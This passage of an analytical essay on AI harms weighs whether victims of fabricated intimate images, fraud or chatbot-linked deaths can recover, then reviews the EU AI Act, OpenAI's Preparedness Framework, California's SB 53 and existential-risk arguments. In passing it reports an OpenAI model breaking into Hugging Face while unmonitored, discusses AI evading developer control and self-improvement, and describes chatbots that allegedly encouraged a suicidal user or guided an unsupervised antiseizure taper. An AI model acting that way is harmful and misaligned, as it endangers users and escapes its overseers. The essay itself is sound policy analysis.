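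How CCDH defined a sexualised image affects the 3 million total much more than sampling error, which would seldom change it by more than about 30,000 images. CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH also didn't look at the original photographs or the users' requests, or determine who had consented. So 3 million is the best available estimate of sexualised images, but not of abusive ones, and one victim may appear in many of them. Consent can't excuse the images of children, which CCDH put at about 23,000. That estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction.

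At CCDH's average rate, each day of delay added about 270,000 sexualised images. The January restrictions reduced the supply from X but did not remove the images already in circulation. X can delete posts and xAI can delete files from its servers, but neither can delete a copy on someone's phone. Anyone who still has the original photograph can also make a new image with another generator.

Unlike a leaked diagnosis, a fabricated image can be shown to be false, which helps a teacher whose employer thinks she posed for it. But the image can humiliate her even if nobody is deceived, since her pupils may pass it around knowing it is fake. Khan and Prithula similarly rate reputational harm as difficult to undo fully, because stigma can persist after a person has been cleared.

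### What helps the people exposed

The main US law on such images is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Platforms had a year from then to set up a way for people to request removal. Since 19 May 2026, about four months after the Grok episode, they have had to remove a reported image and any "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The FTC enforces this duty, and the civil penalty is $53,088 per violation (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

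The victim has to find and report the image herself, and the 48 hours start only when she makes a valid request. If someone posts an image on Monday and the victim reports it on Friday, the platform may lawfully leave it up until Sunday. By then, most of the people who will ever see the post may have seen it. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) recommends that platforms number each request so that victims can follow its progress, which would also help investigators check whether platforms meet the deadline.

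An experiment from before the deadline suggests that legal duties affect whether platforms remove images. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half as copyright violations and half as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks. US copyright law gives platforms a strong reason to act on such reports, while no comparable federal removal duty then covered nonconsensual nudity. The experiment was small and covered one platform. Repeating it now would be a good test of the Act.

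Platforms can stop known images from reappearing by checking uploads for matches. StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, lets an adult create a digital fingerprint of an image without the image leaving their device. Participating platforms then compare the fingerprint with what people upload. This works against reposts of the same file and often of slightly altered ones, but not on sites that don't take part. A newly generated image of the same person has a different fingerprint, so the victim would have to repeat the process.

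The same charity's Revenge Porn Helpline, which reports images on behalf of victims, says it gets more than 90 per cent of them removed. This is the charity's own figure and covers only images it knows about. Even at that rate, a victim whose image has been copied many times may not be rid of every copy. If each copy has a 90 per cent chance of removal, independently of the others, the chance that all n copies disappear is 0.9ⁿ, which is 90 per cent for one copy, about 35 per cent for ten and about half of one per cent for 50. Removing 45 of 50 copies still spares the victim many viewers, but someone can repost the image from any of the other five.

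For leaked facts, European law offers a similar partial remedy. People can ask a search engine to stop showing certain pages in results for their name. A study of Google's first five years under this rule covered requests about 3.2 million web addresses, and Google removed a little under half of them from those results. Some refusals were probably right, since the public has a legitimate interest in facts such as a politician's fraud conviction. Even when Google removes a page from its results, the page stays on the site that published it. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that Google needed to remove results only from its versions for EU countries, as Bogen and colleagues describe.

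Even so, removal from search results may be most of what a private person needs. If an employer searches for the man with HIV and finds nothing, the man is close to where he was before the leak, at least with people who haven't already heard. Removal helps much less against someone who means harm. A former partner who has saved a fabricated image can post it again years later. A court can order him to delete it, but the woman in the image has no way to check whether he has.

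## Can fraud losses be repaid, and does compensation count as recovery?

Fraud is the hardest case for the view that all harm from present AI systems is irreversible, because victims can be repaid and replacement money is normally as good as the money they lost. But victims usually get their money back only if a bank freezes it before the fraudster moves it, or if the law makes someone else pay.

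### How often victims get their money back

People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, including $17.7 billion to fraud, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). A team at the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects the complaints, asks banks to freeze stolen money. The team acted in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58 per cent. The frozen money was less than 4 per cent of reported fraud losses. The team's cases were probably unusually favourable, since a freeze works only while the money is still in an account that a bank can find.

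Recovering stolen money depends heavily on speed. In August 2025, people buying a home wired more than $449,000 to a swindler impersonating their attorneys. Their real attorneys tried the receiving bank without success, but when the FBI's team asked for a freeze, the bank confirmed that the full amount was still there. Even frozen money may not go straight back to its owner. In another case the FBI describes, an account that had received $1.3 million from an elderly buyer also held money from other victims, so somebody had to work out who owned what.

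Cryptocurrency investment fraud caused the largest losses of any fraud type in the FBI's figures, at $7.2 billion. Cryptocurrency transfers usually don't go through a bank, so nobody can cancel them. Some victims then meet a second swindler, who poses as an official or a lawyer and offers to recover their money. Reported losses in cryptocurrency cases involving these recovery scams totaled $1.4 billion, although that may include the victims' original losses.

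Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to repay most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a swindler tricks someone into sending money. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which made the rule, says that firms repaid £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88 per cent of the money lost in claims covered by the rule. Firms need not repay more than £85,000 per claim and may deduct up to £100.

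The 88 per cent excludes nearly a third of the roughly 438,300 claims victims made, because those claims fell outside the rule. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* lists card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency among the exclusions, so the rule does not cover the type of fraud that costs Americans most. Firms can also refuse to pay customers who were complicit or particularly careless, though they rejected only 3 per cent of claims for lack of care. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports an estimate by Frontier Economics, the consultants who reviewed the policy, that firms now repay 65 per cent across all claims, covered or not, up from 54 per cent.

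Small losses also have little effect on an average weighted by value. The most common cases in the regulator's research were purchase scams of under £200, according to FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*. If a bank deducts £100 from a loss of £150, the victim gets back only a third. In a survey by the Payment Systems Regulator (2025), over a third of victims said they had received nothing, and about half of those had never asked, mostly because they did not know they could.

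### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI labelled 22,364 of the 2025 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 per cent of total losses. The label requires only that a complaint contain "a reference to artificial intelligence", so a complaint about buying shares in a non-existent AI company would qualify even if the swindler wrote every message without AI. The label can also miss scams that used AI, because people who receive a fluent, friendly message usually can't tell whether a model wrote it.

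The FBI believes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. It points out that investment losses labelled as AI-related came to $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion. But the same gap would appear if most investment swindlers hadn't used AI, so the $893 million is neither a minimum nor a maximum. That total also combines chatbots with cloned voices and fabricated videos. Swindlers ran the same schemes for decades with human writers, and the total doesn't show how many victims would have paid without AI.

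A theft from Arup, a British engineering and design firm, provides clearer evidence, but only about one case. In early 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a "confidential transaction" that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, according to Dezeen. He had doubts until he joined a video call with people who appeared to be the officer and other colleagues. He then sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers, according to Fortune (2024). He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters.

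All the money was gone by the time the police received a report on 29 January, and a week later they had arrested nobody, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). None of these news reports mentions that Arup got any of it back. The firm said that its financial stability and operations "were not affected". It had more than 18,000 employees, so the loss came to about $1,400 per employee, which a large company can absorb. Arup therefore recovered in the sense that it bore the loss and carried on as before, whereas the same theft would have ruined almost any family.

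No change to a model could have restored the money. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that the scammer used deepfake technology to generate the video of the officer speaking. A company hosting the program might have been able to block the next fake video, but nobody could have blocked it if the scammer ran an open-weight model on their own computer. Either way, the money was already in five Hong Kong bank accounts, and only freezing them quickly could have kept it there. Before the first transfer, a call to the real officer on a known number would probably have prevented the loss.

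Britain's rule would not have helped a firm like Arup. It covers individuals, charities and businesses with an annual income below £1 million, and its limit of £85,000 is less than 0.5% of what Arup lost.

### What repayment leaves behind

Repayment returns the stolen sum, but the victim may have lost more. Suppose a woman borrows £10,000 at 24 per cent a year to help a man she met online, and learns six months later that a swindler invented him. She has paid about £1,200 in interest. If her bank deducts £100 and repays £9,900, and nobody covers the interest, she is still £1,300 short. If she had found out within a week, she would have lost little more than the £100, since British firms decide 82 per cent of claims within five business days. But UK Finance, the banks' trade body, points out that victims of romance and investment fraud may not realise for a long time that they have been deceived.

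Repayment can also come too late to undo the whole loss. Home buyers who get their deposit back after the seller has accepted another offer have still lost the house.

Fraud can also make people ill. In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78 per cent of whom had not known they were being defrauded. It referred 38 of them, about one in 100, to specialists for suicide intervention. A 2015 survey for the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, an American non-profit, found that nearly two thirds of fraud victims had suffered at least one serious non-financial effect, most often severe stress, anxiety or trouble sleeping. These figures cover victims in general, so they don't show how much distress remains after repayment.

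There is less evidence about repaid victims. The British regulator's research found that they felt more vigilant about fraud, according to FF News. This counts against the worry that refunds make people careless, but some of that vigilance may be a lasting loss of trust. People defrauded shortly after Britain's rule took effect in October 2024 were more likely to get their money back than those defrauded shortly before. Researchers could compare the later health and debts of people in the two groups who lost similar sums.

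Shame may be particularly hard to compensate for. Victims of romance fraud often blame themselves for believing the swindler, and they also lose a relationship that mattered to them. A bank can refund the money they sent, but it can't restore the relationship, because the person they loved never existed.

### Goodin's two kinds of compensation

In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation, which helps explain why a refund can replace the lost money but fail to repair anything else. *Means-replacing* compensation gives people equivalent means to pursue the same ends as before, as an artificial leg does for someone who has lost a leg. *Ends-displacing* compensation helps them pursue different ends that leave them equally satisfied overall. Goodin's example is an expensive Mediterranean cruise for someone who has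 been bereaved. If the cruise worked perfectly, the person would be "as well off but differently off".

Many economists would see no reason to prefer one kind to the other, because a woman who is equally happy with two bundles of goods has no complaint when somebody swaps one for the other. Goodin replies that she never agreed to the swap. If someone sold his house without permission, he argues, he would have a grievance even at an excellent price that he would have accepted, because the decision was his to make. He adds that people organise their lives around particular projects, and that pushing them from one project to another makes their lives less coherent even if the new project is just as good.

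Something irreplaceable can still have a price, since artists sell unique paintings every day. The objection is to forcing someone to give it up for money. Goodin concludes that only means-replacing compensation can make an otherwise wrongful loss legitimate. He was writing about governments, which can at least claim to act for the public. A company that injures someone while selling a product seems to have a weaker claim to impose such an exchange.

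A repaid bank transfer is close to a pure case of means-replacing compensation, because the victim can spend the money as they had planned if it arrives in time. Goodin thinks market prices matter for this reason. A court can use them to value a lost object, but more importantly, they show that the owner can buy another.

A leaked diagnosis is a mixed case. If a man loses his job because his employer learns that he has HIV, back pay and an equally good job elsewhere would restore his means of earning a living. But if he wanted to keep the diagnosis from his colleagues, no payment can make that possible again. He could use the money to move to a city where nobody knows him, which would give him back some privacy, but he would have to leave his friends. Damages for his humiliation are ends-displacing, because whatever he buys with them will serve a different end from the one he lost.

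Neither kind of compensation can help a person who has died, because they have no ends left to pursue. If a mother who supported her children dies, money can replace her wages and pay for childcare, which restores some of the family's means to the life they had. But any payment for the loss of her company is ends-displacing.

Even this may overstate what compensation can do. *The Irreplaceability of Place*, an article about islanders who may lose their homelands, argues that both of Goodin's kinds of compensation fail for irreplaceable goods, and that offering other satisfactions can add to the harm. Some bereaved parents would probably feel the same about a cheque, particularly if it required them to stop talking about their child.

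### Why courts award damages for a death

English courts once took more literally the fact that a life cannot be restored. Until 1846 they generally refused claims for causing a death, so a railway company might owe a large sum to a passenger it had injured but nothing to the widow of one it had killed. Parliament changed the law that year to let families claim.

Part of the reason is that relatives have losses of their own, some of which money can replace. But this explains little when a teenager dies. A 16-year-old seldom supports anyone, so the parents may have almost no lost income to claim, although their loss is among the worst a person can suffer. England and Wales also have a fixed award for bereavement, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020. That sum cannot make up for the loss of a child. Goodin describes such payments as largely symbolic and, borrowing a lawyer's phrase,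 says they are meant to provide "solace" rather than "substitutes".

Damages also deter harm, and can do so even when they don't benefit the victim. Courts have awarded money to people with brain injuries so severe that they could not know what they had lost. Goodin explains these awards by the principle that it should not be "cheaper to kill than to maim". By the same reasoning, a company that owed nothing for a death would have a financial reason to prevent nonfatal injuries but not fatal ones.

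A payment may also acknowledge that the company did wrong, though money alone does this poorly. In *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, Hayenhjelm describes the dominant view that compensation can't fully repair a moral wrong without punishment or an apology. She distinguishes payments that express regret from those that only try to make up the loss. A company that settles a lawsuit over a suicide without admitting fault would normally be making the second kind, even if its executives feel regret.

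Courts ordinarily let people act and make them pay for any damage afterwards. But a risk of irreparable harm, which money could not adequately repair, is a reason to grant an injunction first. This does not imply that victims should get nothing if the harm happens anyway. A court could forbid a dangerous practice because it might kill someone, and later award damages to the family of a person the practice killed.

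Losing money is not usually irreparable in this sense, because a later judgment can replace the money. Fraud is an exception in practice, because a swindler who has emptied an account and disappeared will never pay a judgment. For this reason, courts in England and Hong Kong can freeze a defendant's assets before trial if there is a real risk that the defendant will hide them. Whether a loss can be repaired depends partly on what was lost and partly on whether anyone able to pay is still there when the court decides.

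### Who pays, and what payment changes

When a British bank repays a defrauded customer, the swindler usually still has the money. The loss has moved from the customer to the payment industry, and probably in part to its other customers. This is real recovery for the victim, who can spend the repayment as she would have spent her own money, but society as a whole has recovered nothing unless requiring repayment prevents later frauds.

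Requiring firms to reimburse victims may well reduce fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) splits the cost of reimbursement equally between the firm that sent the payment and the firm that received it, which gives the receiving firm a reason to find out who is opening its accounts. Frontier Economics estimated that the policy reduced losses by £73 million a year and prevented nearly 35,000 scams. The firms with the most fraud beforehand improved most, as one would expect if the prospect of paying had changed their behaviour. After allowing for the firms' extra costs, Frontier Economics put the short-term net benefit at £17 million to £29 million.

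UK Finance disputes that repayment is stopping fraud, arguing that the review counted frauds by the date of payment and that victims may report recent ones much later. The objection is fair, because late reports would make the latest losses look smaller than they are, but it doesn't easily explain why the worst firms improved most. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* also cautions that domestic consumer fraud of this type is only a fraction of the £1.3 billion that Britain lost to fraud in 2025, so some fraudsters may have changed methods.

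The rule gives only the companies that pay an incentive to prevent fraud. If a swindler uses a chatbot to write to his victims, the banks have to reimburse them, not the chatbot's developer. Banks can delay a suspicious transfer, but they can't make a model refuse to write a fake love letter. UK Finance complains that only its own sector reimburses victims, although most scams start online or by phone.

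Liability for injuries works in the same way, and gives developers little incentive to prevent them if few victims win in court. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 million a year and would prevent one death a year, for which a court would award $5 million. If only one family in five sues and wins, the developer expects to pay $1 million a year without the safeguard, so a company that looked only at its costs would not install it. If half the families won, the expected payment would be $2.5 million a year, and the same company would install it.

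But a developer would be misusing compensation if it installed safeguards only when they cost less than damages. Goodin compares paying £100,000 to a soldier's widow after snipers have killed him with using that figure beforehand to decide whether to buy soldiers flak jackets. The widow should have the money, even though it is inadequate, but neither she nor her husband had agreed to his death in exchange for it.

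## Whose recovery counts in law and in developers' safety frameworks?

Courts award compensation after a harm has happened, while safety laws and developers' own safety frameworks determine which harms a company must try to prevent. Some of these texts use words such as "irreversible" or "irremediable", but apply them to different things. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the injured person's point of view, while OpenAI's framework and the main American state laws depend mostly on how many people are hurt or how much money is lost.

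### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) recognises physical, psychological, societal and economic harm. Many of its duties apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets public benefits. An annex lists these uses by area, and Article 7 lets the European Commission add others within the same areas if they are at least as dangerous. The 2024 text requires the Commission to weigh eleven factors, including how severe the harm could be and whether the people affected could realistically opt out.

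One factor, in Article 7(2)(i), is how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means of correcting it. Under the same provision, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily corrigible or reversible. Suppose a program wrongly stops a disabled man's benefits, and he falls ill because he can't heat his home. Even if the supplier corrects the program in an hour and the benefits office pays him the arrears, the damage to his health still wouldn't count as easy to reverse. The provision is about what happened to the man, so it concerns victim-side recovery.

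It is a legal presumption, since some injuries to health, such as some rashes, do reverse easily. With the presumption, the Commission doesn't have to argue with companies about how well particular victims have recovered. Another of the eleven factors is whether existing law offers effective redress. In assessing that factor, the Commission must disregard claims for damages, so a victim's right to sue for money is no reason to leave a dangerous use off the list.

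However, the provision is only one factor, and the Commission can't use Article 7 to add a whole new area to the annex. The existing areas include education, employment and law enforcement, but not companionship or general conversation. The EU's clearest rule about victims' recovery would therefore not easily cover the conversations in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

Article 3(49) uses "irreversible" differently. It defines the serious incidents that providers of high-risk systems must report to the authorities, including a person's death, serious harm to someone's health, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Only the disruption has to be irreversible, so a badly broken leg could count even if it heals. Legislators probably wanted to exclude brief faults in power or water systems. Taken literally, though, the word might exclude nearly all power cuts, however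 long, because engineers almost always restore the supply eventually.

So one death is enough to require a report, regardless of who can recover. But a provider has up to ten days to report a death, compared with at most two for an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. The shorter deadline for infrastructure makes sense if the authorities can still stop a failure from spreading through an electricity grid, but a quick report of a death could also protect other users.

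The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It justifies the ban partly by citing the "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms" to victims. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

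The ban sets no minimum number of victims. A company that released a feature like Grok's without safeguards would probably breach it on the day of release, even if it restricted the feature two weeks later. When images can't be reliably recalled, a rule that applies before any are made is more useful than a deadline for removing them.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models separate duties concerning "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can meet these duties. It lists difficulty of reversal among several characteristics that can contribute to making a risk systemic, along with how quickly harm arrives and whether one harm tends to set off others. A risk counts as difficult to reverse if it would cause lasting changes that people could undo only with extraordinary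 effort, or not at all.

Although that wording could cover one person's permanent liver damage, a systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, so in practice the lasting changes are mainly to society. Under the Code's reporting rules, which do cover harm to individuals, a developer should report a death involving its model within ten days.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it complies with the Code and with California law. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, rather than a chatbot that draws a lonely user into a delusion. OpenAI also suggests that monitoring after release may suit this risk better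 than testing beforehand. That may be right for a campaign that takes months to shift public opinion, but monitoring helps a user in crisis only if somebody acts on it in time.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements. It manages what it considers the most serious risks under a separate document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. The company tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

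- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** there is a plausible scenario in which severe harm occurs.
- **Net new:** nobody could have brought about the outcome at that scale or cost, or with so little skill, using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy them.

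OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Three kinds of capability currently meet the criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The death of Bowen Wan, the epilepsy patient whose parents are suing OpenAI, can be used to test the definition, assuming for the sake of argument that their allegations are true. The causal path is plausible, since an unsupervised taper of antiseizure medication can lead to fatal seizures. The danger is measurable, because OpenAI could test how its models respond when simulated patients ask for help with such a taper. Whether the danger is net new is debatable, because websites gave bad medical advice in 2021 but didn't answer a frightened patient's messages day and night. Her death is irremediable, but it doesn't meet the severity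 criterion, because she was one person and the definition requires thousands.

The fifth criterion concerns only the remedy of "severe harms", and one death isn't a severe harm under the definition because too few people are harmed. Strictly, then, the question of remedying her death would never arise.

A harm can meet the fifth criterion by being instantaneous, so it doesn't have to be irremediable. A cyberattack that stopped a country's payments for a week and cost $300 billion could meet it even if insurers later repaid every victim. Yet a harm from which the victim can't recover may not qualify.

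OpenAI's definition doesn't require the thousands of victims to be hurt in one event. The hypothetical fault described earlier, which seriously injures one in every million of a chatbot's 500 million users each week, would injure 6,000 people in 12 weeks. If the injuries were grave, that would reach the threshold, although no single day would look like a catastrophe. The threshold itself therefore doesn't prevent OpenAI from tracking dangers that accumulate in this way.

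But OpenAI removed persuasion, the tracked category closest to the effects alleged in the lawsuits, from the second version of its framework. It says the risks of persuasion don't fit its criteria. It doesn't identify which criterion they fail, though it mentions its specific definition of severe harm. It now handles political manipulation through usage rules and investigations, and studies its models' effects on emotional well-being outside the framework.

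Before release, a model with "High" capability in a tracked category needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In a footnote, OpenAI accepts that it may not learn enough from past deployments, since it may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". It makes this exception to iterative deployment only for harm on a very large scale. For faults that kill users one at a time, it still expects to learn as it deploys its models.

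OpenAI still tests for some of those faults before release. Its standard safety tests for new models already covered suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. But the Preparedness Framework does not make release conditional on the results of these tests, although it does set such a condition for help with a biological weapon.

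### What has changed since August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI said the revised framework would bring together safeguards across training and deployment. The announcement did not mention changing the definition of severe harm or the fifth criterion.

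OpenAI still uses the existing levels. In September, *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first model with Critical cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then concluded that the new safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Later that month, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify its practices for safety cases.

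OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has sections on tracked categories and on High and Critical capabilities. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the card rates both new models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It also identifies GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's first publicly released model rated High for self-improvement. With the changes so far, precautions against large harms begin earlier, during training, but the framework still does not cover smaller irremediable harms.

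### Catastrophic risk in state law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) sets a much lower threshold than OpenAI's. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks.

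New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

Society would survive many of the events these thresholds describe. Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,300 people in 2005 and did about $125 billion of damage, far above California's thresholds. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, enough to meet even OpenAI's definition of severe harm. American institutions kept working after both. A loss of $300 billion would be about 1 per cent of what the American economy produces in a year.

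The thresholds are minimums, so they also cover far worse events. OpenAI's Critical level for biology describes a novel agent that could cause millions of deaths, and its level for self-improvement refers to losing human control of AI. OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* explicitly included existential risk in its definition of catastrophic risk, along with severe harm to "many individuals". But neither version treats an event that destroys society's ability to recover as a separate category, so the thresholds don't mark the boundary drawn by people who think catastrophe differs in kind from ordinary harm.

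California's definition doesn't depend on reversibility either. If a model acting alone carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $1.1 billion of insured equipment, the attack would meet the threshold even if insurers replaced everything. An attack that killed 40 people and did little damage to property would not meet it, even though the deaths are irreversible.

A single death can still be enough to require a report in California, as it can in the EU. Developers in the state must report critical safety incidents, which include a death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control over a frontier model or from the theft of its parameters. But a chatbot that gave a user dangerous advice during an ordinary conversation would normally not be out of control in this sense, so the duty would not cover most of the deaths in the lawsuits.

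| Text | What must be hard to reverse | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 7(2)(i) | The outcome for the people affected | None |
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | Only the disruption of infrastructure | One death or serious injury to health |
| EU Code of Practice | Lasting changes, mainly to society | Significant impact on the EU market |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Severe harm, unless it is felt at once | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
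| California's SB 53 | Nothing | More than 50 people, or $1 billion in property damage |

### Are high thresholds justified?

If hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot, almost any useful ability will eventually contribute to a death. A recipe may omit a warning about nuts, or a suggested hiking route may cross a flooded river. If one foreseeable death were enough to trigger OpenAI's procedure for pathogen design, OpenAI would have to apply it to recipes too, and staff who should be studying pathogens would spend much of their time on recipes. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its high bar, saying it wants the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size.

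Strict safeguards also inconvenience users. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitoring would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work. People may accept these interruptions from a model that can break into well-protected networks, but they would have less reason to accept them from a model used for meal suggestions.

Another argument is that large technical dangers are easier to measure before release. A laboratory can test whether a model can break into a hardened browser, whereas the effect of a conversation depends on who is reading it. But this difference doesn't separate the two groups cleanly, because OpenAI already scores its models on difficult conversations about suicide. Those tests measure the quality of answers rather than deaths, but tests of biological knowledge don't measure deaths either. Both measure something the developer believes contributes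 to the harm.

Defenders can also point out that a safety framework isn't the only protection people have. OpenAI says its other safety work addresses many harms below the threshold. The European Union's AI Act leaves existing rights to compensation intact, and a newer EU directive on product liability, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and medically recognised psychological injury. Most legal systems similarly leave a single wrongful death to the ordinary courts and have special regimes for nuclear plants.

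The weakness of this division is that liability mostly applies after the injury, and it deters developers only if enough families win in court. A framework that requires prevention only above a numerical threshold therefore leaves compensation, the least helpful remedy for them, to some of the people who most need prevention.

California's requirement of a single incident creates another problem. Suppose one model contributes to a death every week, each in a different town, while another causes one accident that kills 51 people. After a year the first has contributed to 52 deaths, but only the second could meet the threshold. There are reasons to treat the accident differently, since it may overwhelm hospitals and it leaves the developer no chance to correct the model after the first few deaths. But that chance helps only if the developer notices those deaths. Scattered deaths are harder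 to connect with a model than one large accident, so the first model could go on contributing to deaths for years.

Lowering the number to one would bring back the problem of the recipes. Regulators could instead keep high thresholds for decisions such as halting development, and add specific duties for products that foreseeably contribute to irremediable injuries. Governments already work at both scales in public health. Their drug regulators may withdraw a medicine because of a rare fatal side effect, and they separately prepare for pandemics. Under the UN's human rights standard, severity depends on irremediability as well as the number of people affected, so an impact on a few people can still be severe.

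The EU's ban on fabricated intimate images shows that legislators can prohibit conduct without setting a minimum number of victims. They would still have to choose which conduct to cover. Encouraging a suicidal user and planning how a user will stop antiseizure drugs without medical supervision are good candidates, because the danger is easy to foresee and a prohibition would restrict other users very little.

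## Does irreversible harm to individuals show that catastrophe is not different in kind?

Irreversible harm to individuals refutes the popular form of the discontinuity claim, which is that people can undo present harms but not a catastrophe. It does not refute the narrower claim that somebody can still correct course after present harms but nobody could after some catastrophes. The philosophers behind the discontinuity claim mostly meant this narrower version, which places the discontinuity well above the statutory thresholds.

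### Bostrom, Ord and Yudkowsky

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and severity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills them, or cripples them so badly that they can no longer live the sort of life they hoped for. Bostrom's examples of personal risks are a stolen car, which is endurable, and death, which is terminal. For a country, a recession is endurable, while genocide is terminal for the people it destroys. He calls a risk existential only if it is both global and terminal.

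In effect, Bostrom already distinguished society's recovery from the recovery of the people harmed. He counts death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison as terminal for the person. He adds that humanity could recover from a world war that was terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups, and that calling such a war endurable does not make it acceptable.

He gave existential risks their own category largely because people would have to manage them differently. People have learned to deal with poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, through many disasters. Nobody could learn from an existential disaster afterwards, so people would have to foresee it and pay to prevent it before anything like it had happened.

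In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) reaches the same conclusion. He writes that existential risks require "foresight rather than trial and error" because they "allow no second chances". His definition covers anything that would permanently destroy humanity's potential, including extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which it never recovers, and a dystopia with no way out. He excludes new dark ages, even though they would be terrible, because humanity's potential could outlast them.

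Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, applies the idea to AI in *AGI Ruin*. He argues that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He accepts that they can learn a lot from weaker systems, whose failures people survive. He thinks that if humanity could go back four years after every fatal attempt and try again, researchers would find out within a century which ideas worked.

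Yudkowsky goes further than Bostrom and Ord by doubting that lessons from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. Some problems may appear only in highly capable systems, and others may return there after a patch has suppressed them in weaker ones. If so, a developer's success in fixing today's chatbots is poor evidence that it could control a much more capable system.

He says he would accept a powerful and useful system with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and that if anyone survives, the problem of alignment has been solved well enough for him. He is asking whether anyone is left and treats the number of deaths as a separate matter, although few people would call a billion deaths a success.

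### The argument as premises and conclusion

The reasoning these writers share can be set out in five steps:

1. People make technologies safe largely by correcting them after failures.
2. They can do this only if, after a failure, somebody is alive, can find out what went wrong and has the power to change what happens next.
3. The present failures of language models leave such people.
4. An existential catastrophe would leave none.
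5. Therefore people cannot make AI safe against existential catastrophe in the way they largely make it safe against present failures.

Engineers also find faults through testing and analysis before anything fails, so safety never depends entirely on correction after failure. The conclusion requires only that such correction contributes substantially to safety. No step in the argument concerns whether victims recover.

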